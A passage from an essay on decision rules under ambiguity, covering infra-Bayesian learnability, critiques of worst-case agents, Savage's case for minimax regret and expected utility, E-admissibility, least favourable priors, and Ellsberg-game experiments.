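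The Hurwicz rule also passes, whatever weight it gives the best case. Every rule that never lowers its score when a set of distributions gets larger seems to pass too. Under those rules the agent can treat Nature as a collaborator, and Kosoy does not find them very interesting.

Other rules that look reasonable fail. One is to calculate the worst case separately for two kinds of reward and add the results. Suppose an agent can take a daily ration that contains a quarter-unit each of food and water, or open a crate that contains one unit of either food or water. Consider three partial models:

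| | Score of the ration | Score of the crate |
|---|---|---|
| Crates always contain food | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Crates always contain water | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Crates may contain either | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

To do well under the first two models, the agent must learn to open crates when all of them so far have contained food, and also when all of them have contained water. Either history is possible under the third model too. The worst-case supply of food there is close to zero, because all the crates might contain water, and the worst-case supply of water is close to zero because they might all contain food. The policy therefore scores about 0 under the third model, although taking the ration every day would score 0.5. The rule adds up two worst cases that cannot both happen, and the agent can learn only from the one that does. Applying maximin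 to the total of food and water avoids the problem, because a crate always contains one unit in all.

Kosoy also reports that a rule can fail if it adds a worst-case score to a score that never falls as the set grows. She then asks whether any rules are learnable besides the Hurwicz family, which includes maximin, and the rules that never penalise a larger set. Any such rules would offer interesting ways to generalise infra-Bayesianism. If there are none, she thinks this would be a novel justification of maximin. The problem still appears to be open.

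If the answer is no, the learnability test would leave us with the Hurwicz rules, and the Hurwicz reduction would then express their choices in terms of maximin. But the test would still not favour pessimism, since an extreme optimist passes it too. It would not rule out minimax regret either, because Kosoy's $D$ depends only on what could happen under the chosen policy, while regret also depends on what other policies would have achieved. Kosoy also poses the problem for continuous rules, so discontinuous ones would need a separate argument. Even so, this is probably the most promising of her arguments for maximin itself, because it would connect the choice of rule to the learner's limitations.

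### The hot stove

Matolcsi doubts that partial models are as undemanding as they first appear. The theory should let an agent learn that a hot stove burns without modeling the rest of the world. Suppose that touching the stove adds a loss of 1, and that the rest of the day, which none of the agent's models describe, can add a loss of up to 10. An agent that avoids the stove can guarantee a loss of at most 10. If the rest of the day goes well and adds only 4, the agent can touch the stove and lose 5, which is still within the guarantee. A policy of touching the stove only on good days therefore has no learning regret.

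In Matolcsi's deliberately absurd example, the agent finds a coin in its pocket, cannot explain why a malevolent Murphy would allow this, and celebrates by touching the stove. To avoid this, the agent needs partial models that account for most of its good fortune. A model that limited the loss from everything else to 4 a day would work here, because touching the stove would then push the agent's loss above the guaranteed limit.

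The obvious solution is to include models that limit the average loss from everything else, but Matolcsi argues that it is hard to say over what period to average. If the period is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck can refute every such model. If it is the agent's whole life, the model has to depend on the discount factor, which the definition of learnability does not allow. If models could depend on it, one might predict that stoves burn for the first half of the agent's life and then turn things to gold, which the agent could test only by burning itself for half its life.

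A commenter under Matolcsi's post, apparently Kosoy, argued that touching the stove is exploration, and that early chemists must also have looked foolish to their neighbours. Matolcsi answered that his agent has already explored and knows that the stove burns, and that good weather should not undo what it has learned. The commenter then conceded that low learning regret does not rule out touching the stove, but maintained that a natural learning algorithm would do it only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

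They also consider a stricter requirement, that the policy should remain optimal when a little random noise affects the world. Good days would then sometimes happen by accident, and touching the stove would waste part of them. But this requirement is not enough, because a more detailed model in which touching the stove somehow causes the good luck might also be true. The tentative conclusion is that an agent with a rich enough prior may never completely learn that the stove always burns, and has to keep checking occasionally.

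That position is coherent, but it concedes a lot. Partial models were attractive because they let the learner leave most of the world unspecified, and in Matolcsi's example the unspecified parts undermine the one thing it has learned. He still thinks infra-Bayesianism improves on classical learning theory, which offers no guarantee unless the learner's hypotheses include a complete model of the environment. But he calls the general guarantees proved so far pretty weak, and doubts that anyone will find a class of models detailed enough to be useful and small enough for a realistic agent. The replies are more hopeful, partly because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can work across many domains.

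### Suffering that nobody observes

Matolcsi's other criticism is about values. Many people think that running the same simulation of someone's suffering twice is less than twice as bad as running it once. Suppose the badness of $N$ identical copies grows with $\sqrt N$, and an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating one more copy of the victim. A worst-case agent assumes that the parts of the universe it cannot observe already contain enormous numbers of identical victims. If there are a trillion, one more adds about 0.0000005 to a total badness of a million. The same agent assumes that no hidden copies of the child are enjoying the ice cream, so it counts the treat in full and accepts the trade.

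Kosoy calls the general result the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent acts as if no event had negative value. She regards it as a serious problem. One reply is that the agent will soon see that the world is not as bad as it could be. If the chair in its room is intact, some law must be protecting it, and the agent has no reason to break the chair. This reply works for a chair the agent can see, but Matolcsi's argument relies on places that the agent will never see.

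Someone who counts every copy equally avoids the conclusion, but Kosoy shares the view that copies matter less. She has suggested that the agent would still create little suffering, because it could use the same resources to create something good. Matolcsi doubts this argument because an agent might find that the best way to produce some new pleasure involves a victim, and it would see no harm in creating one.

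Accepting the trade depends on giving no weight to better possibilities. In the best case there are no hidden victims, so creating one does its full harm. If that harm is a million times as large as the benefit of the ice cream, an agent using the Hurwicz rule refuses if it gives the best case a weight above about one in a million. A maximin agent also refuses if its prior gives a similar weight to a partial model that rules out hidden suffering. This remedy isn't available in infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's extension of the theory to agents that are part of the physical world. Utility functions in that theory cannot give anything a negative value, so the agent would accept the trade whatever its prior.

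## The case for other rules

Kosoy moved from minimax regret to maximin mainly because the mathematics was simpler. Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret, thought that maximin could give absurd advice, and he eventually gave up both rules in favor of expected utility. His arguments still make up much of the case for minimax regret and expected utility. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed an alternative that keeps the credal set but doesn't require an agent to rank all her options.

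### The sure-thing principle

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; 2nd ed., first published 1954) describes a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he concludes that he should buy it now. Savage calls this the sure-thing principle and knew of no other principle of choice that people accept so readily, except perhaps that preferences should form a ranking.

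His formal version concerns two acts that have the same results outside some event. Changing those shared results should not change which act the agent prefers. If the event doesn't happen, her choice makes no difference, and if it does happen, the shared results don't occur. Under expected utility, the shared results add the same amount to both acts' scores and cancel out.

Maxmin expected utility violates this principle, as another of Ellsberg's urns shows. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A win is worth 1.

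| | Red | Black | Yellow | Worst expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1/3** |
| Bet on black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2/3** |

The last two bets are the first two with a win on yellow added. A maxmin chooser prefers a bet on red to one on black, but prefers a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. No single probability fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires it to be less likely.

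Savage used his postulates to check his own decisions, much as people use logic to find contradictions in their beliefs. He admitted that he couldn't really refute someone who understood the postulates and preferred to follow her own taste. But anyone who accepts the sure-thing principle, a complete ranking of her options and a few other postulates must choose as if she had a probability for every event, even if she has never tried to estimate one.

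### Undominated plans and their priors

Another argument for expected utility doesn't start from postulates about preference. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state. An act is admissible if no available act dominates it. The argument uses Wald's complete class theorem. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) gives an early version, which shows that under fairly weak conditions, for any procedure there is a Bayes procedure that does at least as well in every state. A Bayes procedure minimises expected loss under some prior.

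Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and an agent can either bet on a colour, with a win worth 1, or accept a sure 0.4. The sure payment is never the best option, whatever the probability of black, because at least one colour has a probability of at least one half. The theorem therefore implies that she has another option at least as good. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets is better, since it guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5.

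When there are finitely many states, the result has a geometric proof. Plot each option as a point, with its utility if the ball is black on one axis and if the ball is red on the other. The two bets are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and choosing between them by tossing coins with different biases gives the points on the line between them. The sure payment, at (0.4, 0.4), lies below that line. Admissible options lie on the upper right edge of the region, and through any point on that edge one can draw a straight line with no option above it. The slope of this line gives the odds under which that option is best.

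When there are infinitely many states, an admissible procedure may not be Bayes for any prior, according to Duanmu and Roy (2021) in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. Under some regularity conditions it is still a limit of Bayes procedures, but such limits can be inadmissible. Duanmu and Roy avoid the regularity conditions by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. They show that a procedure comes within an infinitely small distance of the lowest possible expected loss under one of these priors if and only if no other procedure beats it by some fixed amount in every state.

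An advocate of expected utility can use the theorem to ask what someone would have to believe for her procedure to make sense. Suppose an inspector examines $n$ items, finds $x$ defective, and has to estimate the proportion of defectives $p$, with a loss equal to the square of the error. The usual estimate is $x/n$. The minimax estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{x+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n},$$

which is slightly closer to one half. For a sample of 100,000, its largest expected loss is about 0.6% below that of the usual estimate. But Savage points out that it does better only when $p$ is within about 0.04 of one half. If $p$ is 0.8, the usual estimate has an expected loss about 36% lower.

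The minimax estimate is the Bayes estimate for a prior that puts about 95% of its probability within 0.055 of one half. Few inspectors believe anything like that about a lot they haven't examined. The prior also becomes more concentrated as the planned sample grows, although planning a larger sample gives the inspector no information about the lot. Savage thought that people who dislike the minimax estimate are relying on a personal probability, since they think a value so close to one half is too unlikely to justify the estimate.

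### Ties with a dominated act

The complete class theorem gives an agent no reason to choose a dominated act, but maximin can leave her indifferent between such an act and the one that dominates it. For example, the farmer could be indifferent about using a free fertiliser that helps maize only in a normal season.

| | Dry | Normal | Wet | Worst state | Worst expectation, dry at most 0.2 | Same, each season at least 0.05 |
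|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.25 |
| Fertilised maize | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The two tie under the worst-state rule. They also tie under the 1-in-5 forecast, because the worst distribution assigns zero probability to a normal season. They tie under minimax regret as well, because each has a largest regret of 5, its shortfall from rice in a wet season.

The usual repair is to apply the rule first and then discard any dominated acts among those that tie. In a finite problem at least one act always survives, because an act that dominates a maximin act has at least as good a worst case and is therefore a maximin act too. Savage attached the same condition to minimax regret and called omitting it "an inexcusable violation of the sure-thing principle". The repair prevents the choice of a dominated act, but the maximin ranking itself still rates the tied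 acts as equal.

For a credal set, the last column of the table suggests a less artificial solution, which is to require every distribution in the set to give every state a positive probability. An act that dominates another then has a higher expected utility under every distribution and, since the set is closed, a higher minimum expected utility. The farmer therefore needs no tie-breaker unless she thinks some season might have no chance of occurring.

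### Savage's ladder

A tie-breaker doesn't help with the problem that led Savage to reject maximin. In his example, someone about to use a ladder thinks it may be defective. Buying a new ladder means a loss of 1 unit of utility. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it isn't. Savage then lets her test the old ladder for free. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of sound ladders and 5% of defective ones pass the test.

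| | Defective | Sound | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 | **−1** | 2 |
| Use the old ladder | −10 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Use it only if it passes, otherwise buy | −1.45 | 0.8 | −1.45 | **0.45** |

If the ladder is defective, she loses at least 1 whatever she does. Relying on the test makes her expected loss in that state slightly larger, so under maximin she buys a new ladder whatever the test shows. She would do the same even if a sound ladder were worth 1,000. Savage found it absurd that she would ignore the test. Even a perfect test would only tie with buying a new ladder outright, and she would need the tie-breaker to make use of it.

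Minimax regret subtracts the loss she can't avoid. A defective ladder means a loss of at least 1 whatever she does, so only the extra 0.45 counts against the plan to test it. Throwing away a sound ladder counts as a loss of 2. If she doesn't randomise, the minimax regret plan is therefore to test the ladder and act on the result.

Savage reports that Wald always stated his rule in terms of loss instead of regret, but that Wald considered it typical for the best act in each state to have zero loss. In such problems regret equals loss, so the inspector's minimax estimate would also be her minimax-regret estimate. The two rules give different results in problems like the ladder, where some states are bad whatever one does.

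Savage also had a positive argument for minimax regret. Suppose a friend with good sources says that another act would be better. The agent can reply that her own choice will be at most 0.45 worse than the best she could have done, and the friend may have no similar guarantee for the alternative. Savage found this reply persuasive when the guaranteed figure is small compared with the stakes. He thought this happens often, because a cheap observation can greatly reduce the largest regret. Someone with only a vague sense of her own probabilities might also trust the guarantee more than her estimates.

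He didn't think the argument worked in every case. In the 1950s, an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970 was obviously bad. But if the stake is 1, the largest possible regret is 1 whether one takes the bet or declines it, and the minimax-regret solution is to toss a fair coin to decide.

### Duck instead of chicken

The standing objection to minimax regret, from Herman Chernoff, is that an option the agent doesn't choose can change which of the other options it chooses. In the earlier example, adding taro made the farmer switch from maize to rice. Savage illustrates the problem with a customer who tells the butcher that, since he has geese, she will take a duck instead of a chicken. She doesn't know whether her guests prefer rich or plain food, and she has to buy one bird without tossing a coin to decide. With the following numbers, minimax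 regret would lead her to make this switch.

| | Rich tastes | Plain tastes | Largest regret, no goose | Largest regret, with goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 4 | 6 | **1** | 5 |
| Duck | 5 | 3 | 3 | **4** |
| Goose | 9 | 0 | – | 6 |

The goose raises the best result for guests with rich tastes from 5 to 9. Chicken then falls 5 short of the best result, so duck has the smallest maximum regret. She has learned nothing about her guests and doesn't buy the goose. Under maximin she buys chicken whether or not goose is available.

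Savage agreed that it would be absurd to say that such a rule selects the best act, but he defended it as a rule of thumb for cases where the agent can't work out which act is best. He also thought it made more sense for a group. If "rich" and "plain" stand for two factions on a banquet committee, the goose gives one faction more to lose, and the committee may reasonably compromise on duck because a faction can have a real complaint about what it gave up. It is less clear why someone choosing alone should care how a goose she doesn't intend to buy would turn out.

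By 1971, when he wrote the preface to the second edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. He thought that careful study of admissibility led almost inevitably to personal probabilities. He acknowledged that this view was controversial.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

Expected utility, maximin and minimax regret all score every option on a menu. An agent with a credal set (a set of probabilities) could instead use it to divide the menu into permitted and forbidden options. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, asks which such method the agent should use and collects properties that distinguish the candidates. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, also compares several of these methods.

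Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. With the 1-in-5 forecast, the rule permits the farmer to sow maize, which is best if a normal season is certain, or rice, which is best if a wet season is certain. It excludes millet because maize is better under every distribution in the set. Maximin over the same set also excludes millet, but it selects maize if she has to sow a single crop.

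The rules can also disagree completely. Suppose the chance of drawing a black ball is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can bet on either colour or take a guaranteed 0.4, but can't toss a coin to choose between the bets.

| | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Maximin | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 0.3 | 0.7 | forbidden | permitted |
| Bet on red | 0.3 | 0.7 | forbidden | permitted |
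| Sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | permitted | forbidden |

Maximin selects the sure payment, the only option that E-admissibility forbids. Comparing the options in pairs would not reveal this difference, because E-admissibility permits both the sure payment and a bet when they are the only two options. It forbids the sure payment only when both bets are available, because under each distribution at least one of the bets is then better. Maximality, a more lenient rule, permits all three options because it forbids an option only if a single alternative is better under every distribution.

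Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi and colleagues compare these three rules and show that, if the credal set isn't closed, pairwise comparison can fail to identify the options that are best under some distribution, even when the agent can mix her options. For example, suppose a forecaster knows only that the chance of rain is above one half. She announces a probability, and her penalty is the square of her error. If she announces one half, her penalty is 1/4 whether or not it rains. Any higher figure has a larger expected penalty if the true chance is close enough to one half, so maximin selects one half and maximality permits it. But the best figure is always the true chance, which she knows isn't one half, so E-admissibility forbids announcing one half. If she allowed for a chance of exactly one half, which would close the set, all three rules would permit that announcement.

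Seidenfeld (2004), in *A Contrast Between two Decision Rules*, compares E-admissibility with maximin over a credal set and favours E-admissibility. Maximin ranks all the options but violates the independence axiom, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle, while E-admissibility satisfies independence without giving a complete ranking. In the urn with yellow balls, for instance, adding a win on yellow to both bets raises their expected utilities by the same amount under each distribution, so it can't change which bets E-admissibility permits. Seidenfeld also objects that a maximin agent may pay to avoid free information, a problem that arises in sequences of choices.

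Savage had considered giving up the complete ranking. It appealed to him as a way to represent indecision, but he guessed that it would prove unproductive and said that only enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Joseph Kadane later did some of that work, publishing a representation theorem for partially ordered preferences in 1995. Savage was right that the approach loses some power, since it may tell the farmer to sow either maize or rice without choosing between them.

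### Replies on behalf of maximin

A defender of maxmin expected utility can deny that shared results are always irrelevant. A bet on black has a chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 2/3, but a bet on black or yellow has a chance of exactly 2/3. Adding the win on yellow removes the uncertainty that made black unattractive. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem assumes a preference for hedging, which gives her a reason to care about this. But if she learned that the ball was not yellow and updated each of her distributions, she would want to bet on red again. She would then have to explain why she should keep to her plan.

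A maximin planner can accept the complete class theorem, since it doesn't tell her which prior to use. In a finite problem where she can randomise, her maximin plan is Bayes for the least favourable prior. An advocate of expected utility has to choose a prior too. Pettigrew argues that this choice requires a rule that doesn't use probabilities, because someone choosing her first probabilities has none to work with. His godson, for example, knows only the names of three presidential candidates, one of whom is Joe. The boy could give each candidate a probability of one third, or he could start by dividing his confidence equally between Joe winning and Joe losing. But Pettigrew thinks maximin is at most permissible, and he recommends expected utility once the prior is chosen.

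The inspector's estimate is harder to defend, because no one would choose that prior on the evidence. The defender can at least say that the extra error is small. With 100,000 items and a true proportion of 0.8, the typical error is about 0.0016 for the minimax estimate and 0.0013 for the usual one. If the inspector has good reason to think that $p$ is far from one half, she can also exclude values near one half from her set.

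Credal sets also provide an answer to the ladder example, a strong objection to the worst-state rule. If the agent is sure that the chance of a defect is below 80%, relying on the test has a higher worst expected utility than buying a new ladder. She ignores the test only if she takes seriously the possibility that the ladder is almost certainly defective. Maximin also avoids the duck-and-chicken reversal, because an act's worst case doesn't depend on which other options are available.

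A defender of maximin can cite the sure 0.4 as an objection to E-admissibility. The agent knows that one of the two bets is at least as good as a sure 0.5, but she doesn't know which, and her chance of winning may be only 0.3 if she picks the wrong colour. Her ignorance seems a good reason to take the sure 0.4. If she can toss a coin to choose a colour, the disagreement disappears, because both rules permit the toss. More generally, when an agent with a closed credal set can randomise over finitely many options, E-admissibility permits any plan that maximin selects. She could then use maximin to choose among the E-admissible options, and Levi allowed agents to compare worst cases at that stage. Without a coin, his order of tests would still make her bet on a colour, while maximin alone would have her take the 0.4.

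## Does the rule require belief in an adversary?

An agent who takes a sure 0.4 instead of betting on an unknown urn might suspect that somebody filled the urn to make her lose, or she might suspect nobody and want the option with the best guarantee. Under maximin she makes the same choice in both cases, so we can't tell from the choice what she believes. The difference matters because critics often call worst-case planning paranoid. If the rule makes sense only for someone who believes in an adversary, most people who use it are relying on a false belief.

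People who describe maximin in terms of an opponent could mean that the agent believes something is working against her. They could mean only that she chooses as someone with pessimistic beliefs would, whatever she actually believes. Or they could mean that she ranks plans by what each one guarantees, and that the opponent is a way to picture this calculation. These claims are easy to confuse. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes Nature as a device for expressing the decision maker's attitude to uncertainty, but then says that the decision maker assumes the worst case will happen. An attitude to uncertainty doesn't require that assumption, since a homeowner can insure against fire without assuming that her house will burn down.

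### The least favourable prior

Wald's result about least favourable priors supports the claim that a maximin agent chooses as if she had pessimistic beliefs. For each distribution $P$ in her credal set $C$, let

$$B(P)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]$$

be the most she could expect if she knew that $P$ was correct. The least favourable prior $P^*$ is the distribution in $C$ that makes $B$ as low as possible. Kosoy proved that, under mild technical conditions, every maximin policy for a credal set is optimal for some distribution in the set, as long as the agent can randomise.

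In the game against Nature, $P^*$ is Nature's strategy at the saddle point. No policy can achieve a higher value under $P^*$ than a maximin policy guarantees, so a maximin policy is optimal under $P^*$.

*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) distinguishes preferences from choices. Someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but always chooses as if maximising it. For example, a maximin agent and an expected-utility maximiser may both toss a coin to choose a colour, although only the maximin agent strictly prefers the toss. An observer could tell them apart by taking the coin away and offering the sure payoff of 0.4, which only the maximin agent accepts.

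### One urn at two stakes

The least favourable prior should not be treated as the agent's actual belief, as we can see from the urn. Suppose a correct bet on black pays 1 and a correct bet on red pays $r$, and the agent bets on red with probability $q$. She expects $rq$ if every ball is red and $1-q$ if every ball is black. Her guaranteed expected payoff is highest when these are equal, which gives $q=1/(1+r)$.

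Let $p$ be the probability of drawing red. A bet on red is worth $rp$ and a bet on black is worth $1-p$. The better bet is worth least when both are worth the same, at $p=1/(1+r)$.

| Payoff on red | Payoff on black | How often she bets on red | Guaranteed expectation | Least favourable probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 99 | 1 | 1/100 | 99/100 | 1/100 |

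When the payoff on red rises from 1 to 2, the agent begins to act as if only a third of the balls were red. The urn's contents have not changed, and the larger prize is not evidence about them. The probability changes because it represents the composition that would be worst for her, which depends on the payoffs. If she really believed that a third of the balls were red, she would bet on black when the payoffs were equal, instead of tossing a fair coin.

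The prior also depends on how many of her decisions the plan covers. Suppose she will make two bets on the same urn, one with equal payoffs and one in which red pays 2. If she plans the bets separately, she can guarantee 1/2 and 2/3, or 7/6 in total. If she plans them together, she can guarantee 4/3 by betting on black in the first and on red two-thirds of the time in the second. This joint plan is optimal if red has a probability of 1/3 in both bets. So Kosoy's theorem gives her a single prior for each complete plan, but a larger plan may have a different prior.

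Evidence doesn't necessarily bring the least favourable prior closer to the truth either. If red pays 2 and the agent can draw 20 balls before she bets, putting each one back, the least favourable prior still gives probability 1 to exactly a third of the balls being red, because the draws are then useless to her. Drawing 14 reds would be about 270 times less probable under this prior than if 70% of the balls were red. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* warns that a worst-case prior that fits the data very poorly can determine a minimax decision. It recommends varying only the part of the prior that data cannot revise. This works best when even unlimited data would leave some quantity undetermined.

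How much a bad fit matters depends on why someone uses the rule. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, the economist Sims calls least-favourable-prior methods "appealing shortcut approximations" to decisions based on Savage's axioms, and denies that they improve on such decisions. Anyone who uses them as a shortcut should check that she could accept the prior. Someone who wants only the guarantee doesn't have to accept the prior, because the guarantee holds for every distribution in her set.

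So the theorem doesn't prove that a maximin agent is paranoid, but it doesn't prove a more flattering account of her motives either. Nehring (2016) points out that the official purpose of a representation theorem is to redescribe a class of behaviour conveniently, not to explain it. He notes that Ellsberg's choices might come from different attitudes to risk for different sources of uncertainty, or from a failure to use probabilities coherently.

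### Burning energy to stop Murphy

One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work on infra-Bayesianism worried that their agents would be destructive. He asked what rule could make Murphy's options depend on the agent's actions, and the best answer he could find was a rule about resources. For instance, if every change to the world uses up one of four tokens, an agent that uses one leaves fewer for Murphy. But then a worst-case agent seems to have a reason to destroy resources just so that Murphy can't use them.

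Appel replied that Murphy, a name for the minimum in the formula, "isn't an actual foe" and that it makes no sense to destroy resources to keep them from him. Without Murphy, the only question is whether to spend resources on preventing bad outcomes, which Appel called ordinary risk aversion.

The reader then described a hidden superintelligence that wants to turn the world into a hell and needs energy to do it. If the agent can't rule this out, it might want to waste as much energy as possible. He wondered whether he had reinvented Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm dominates a decision.

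Appel answered that the agent can ignore any hypothesis under which it is doomed whatever it does, because such a hypothesis adds the same amount to every plan's score. The energy hypothesis doesn't drop out in this way, so he worked through it. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and that the agent gives a weight of $w$ to the world being normal and $1-w$ to the energy hypothesis. With illustrative numbers, the worst-case values might be:

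| | Normal world | Harm can grow with available energy |
|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 1 | 0 |
| Burn energy | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Acting normally scores $w$ and burning energy scores 0.3, so the agent acts normally if $w$ is above 0.3. In general, if burning energy is worth $x_1$ in a normal world and at least $x_0$ under the energy hypothesis, the agent acts normally when

$$w(1-x_1)\ge(1-w)\,x_0.$$

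Because utilities have an upper limit, a hypothesis with a tiny weight can't justify a precaution that gives up a lot of utility. Appel added that the agent would probably act normally at first and burn energy only if things started to go badly.

This is a good answer to the charge that the agent acts out of spite, but the rule goes further than ordinary risk aversion. Under the energy hypothesis, abundant energy could lead to a terrible outcome, but perhaps also to a very good one. An expected-utility maximiser who thought acting normally was worth 0.5 on average under that hypothesis would never burn the energy for 0.3. The maximin agent would do so if $w$ were below 0.3, because it counts only the worst outcome the hypothesis allows. This is closer to ambiguity aversion, and it can be wasteful even though the agent isn't trying to thwart anyone.

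A similar exchange took place in the comments on *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An agent is choosing between slot machines in a building that a meteor might be about to hit. One commenter objected that a few actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, would still be worth something if the meteor came, so a maximin agent would spend a lot of time on them. The reply was that it would if it had a single hypothesis that didn't constrain whether the meteor hits. But an agent that gives 95% of its weight to a hypothesis without a meteor will mostly play the machines, while still taking precautions that take little time, such as calling its parents. The weights represent the agent's expectations about meteors, and Murphy doesn't affect them.

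### What a real opponent could do

One way to test Appel's reply is to ask what the agent would pay for. An agent with a real opponent might pay to keep her plan secret, because an opponent who has to guess may guess wrong. She might also offer the opponent money to leave her alone, or leak a false plan.

None of these measures would help her against an urn that somebody filled yesterday. Maximin already evaluates each plan under the worst distribution for that plan, so secrecy would not improve the calculated value. She also cannot bargain with a set of distributions or mislead it. A maximin agent would therefore not pay even a cent for any of these measures, while an agent who believes in an opponent may think they are worth paying for.

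This difference disappears when the set of possible distributions depends on the agent's policy, as it can in Kosoy and Appel's partial models. In Ingrid's bets with Omega, for example, a coin toss that Omega couldn't predict would raise her guaranteed expectation from zero to five cents a round, so she should be willing to pay up to five cents to shield the coin. She wouldn't pay anything to hide the same toss from yesterday's urn. Murphy is still only a minimum, but Omega really is an opponent, and her hypothesis describes what it can do.

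The line between planning for the worst case and believing in an adversary is hardest to draw when the agent knows that something can read her plans but not what it wants. If her credal set allows it to respond in any way it likes, maximin evaluates every plan by the worst possible response. She will then give up some payoff to hide her plans from a reader that may be trying to help her. She doesn't have to believe that it is hostile, but here she acts as she would if she did.

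Kosoy and Appel sometimes use Murphy's supposed motives for convenience. To describe predictors like Omega using only environments that respond to the agent's actions, they write a separate environment for each prediction the predictor could make. If the agent ever acts differently from the prediction, it receives an enormous reward, which they call Nirvana, so the worst case is always an environment whose prediction is correct. Using this device doesn't require believing that the reward is real. A reply in the same comments points out that a best-case agent would need the opposite fiction, in which a wrong prediction sends it to hell. The trick works because the agent judges its options by their minimum value, which supports Appel's view that Murphy is part of the mathematics.

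### Is pessimism accurate?

Murphy also has defenders who think the pessimism is roughly accurate. One commenter on infra-Bayesianism argued that uncertainty usually does make outcomes worse for an agent trying to optimise something. Errors in its model of the world lead it to choose worse actions. It also tends to overestimate the value of the option that looks best, which is known as the optimiser's curse. For example, if ten options are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. Most everyday environments are also already arranged to suit people, so a random change to a city or a human body is likely to do damage.

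These are sensible reasons to expect disappointment, but they don't support assuming the worst. An agent that knows the size of its errors can correct for the optimiser's curse by lowering its estimates, and in the example it should lower the highest one by about 1.5. The curse also affects a maximin agent. If it has to estimate each plan's guarantee, it will probably have overestimated the guarantee of the plan with the highest estimate.

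The commenter also saw that the argument fails in environments that are worse than random. Guessing on a test with five options per question scores 20% on average, so a student who has learned to pick only wrong answers would score higher with a little noise. Similarly, meteorites falling on an old minefield would clear some of the mines. The commenter therefore proposed measuring utility from the level of a completely randomised environment, and having Murphy push outcomes towards that level from either side. That would be a different decision rule, since Murphy would sometimes improve outcomes.

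A more basic difficulty is that we don't need maximin to act on an accurate forecast. If we know roughly how much worse than expected things tend to turn out, we can include this in our probabilities and maximise expected utility. The argument is most useful for choosing a credal set, because it gives us a reason to include distributions in which our plans go somewhat worse than our best model predicts.

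### Betting against another person

In *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, Dominiak and Duersch (2015) tested whether people who avoid unknown odds suspect an opponent. They used a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow in unknown proportion (in the experiment, these were marbles of other colours in cotton bags). Subjects first chose between a bet that paid €4 on red and one that paid €4 on black. They then chose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow, with a separate draw for each question.

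In two of the three groups, another subject, the "filler", decided how many of the 20 balls would be black. A "benevolent" filler received the same amount as the bettor, and a "malevolent" filler received €12 minus the bettor's winnings. In the third group, the standard version, the experimenters filled the urn without saying how. The last column shows how many bettors chose the known odds both times, by picking red in the first question and black or yellow in the second.

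| Group | Who filled the urn | Bettors | Chose known odds twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | A subject who gained when the bettor won | 31 | 22.6% |
| Malevolent | A subject who lost when the bettor won | 33 | 48.5% |
| Standard | The experimenters | 40 | 57.5% |

The benevolent group differed significantly from both the malevolent group (p = 0.039) and the standard group (p = 0.004), which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.49). Many bettors with benevolent fillers bet as if either black or yellow were more common, apparently hoping that their partner had filled the urn with that colour. More of the benevolent fillers did use a single colour, but the pairs had no way to agree on which one, so they gained very little from it.

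Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people treat the usual Ellsberg experiment as a game against the experimenter, who has to pay them if they win. In such a game, expected-utility maximisers can choose the bets with known odds. If the person filling the urn has made black and yellow equally common, no other pair of bets does better, and if the bettor chooses the known odds, a malevolent filler gains nothing by changing the even split. If the filler is friendly, the two players can do better by settling on one colour.

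Dominiak and Duersch also argue that their results count against maxmin expected utility and related models. All the bettors knew the same facts about the number of balls, so these models predict the same choices in every group unless the bettor's credal set or attitude to uncertainty changes. But the filler's incentives are surely evidence about what is in the urn, so a maxmin bettor could reasonably use a different credal set after learning that the filler wants her to win. Dominiak and Duersch answer that a model with freely adjustable sets can explain any result. That is a fair complaint about the model as a scientific theory, but it doesn't show that a bettor who adjusts her set this way is irrational.

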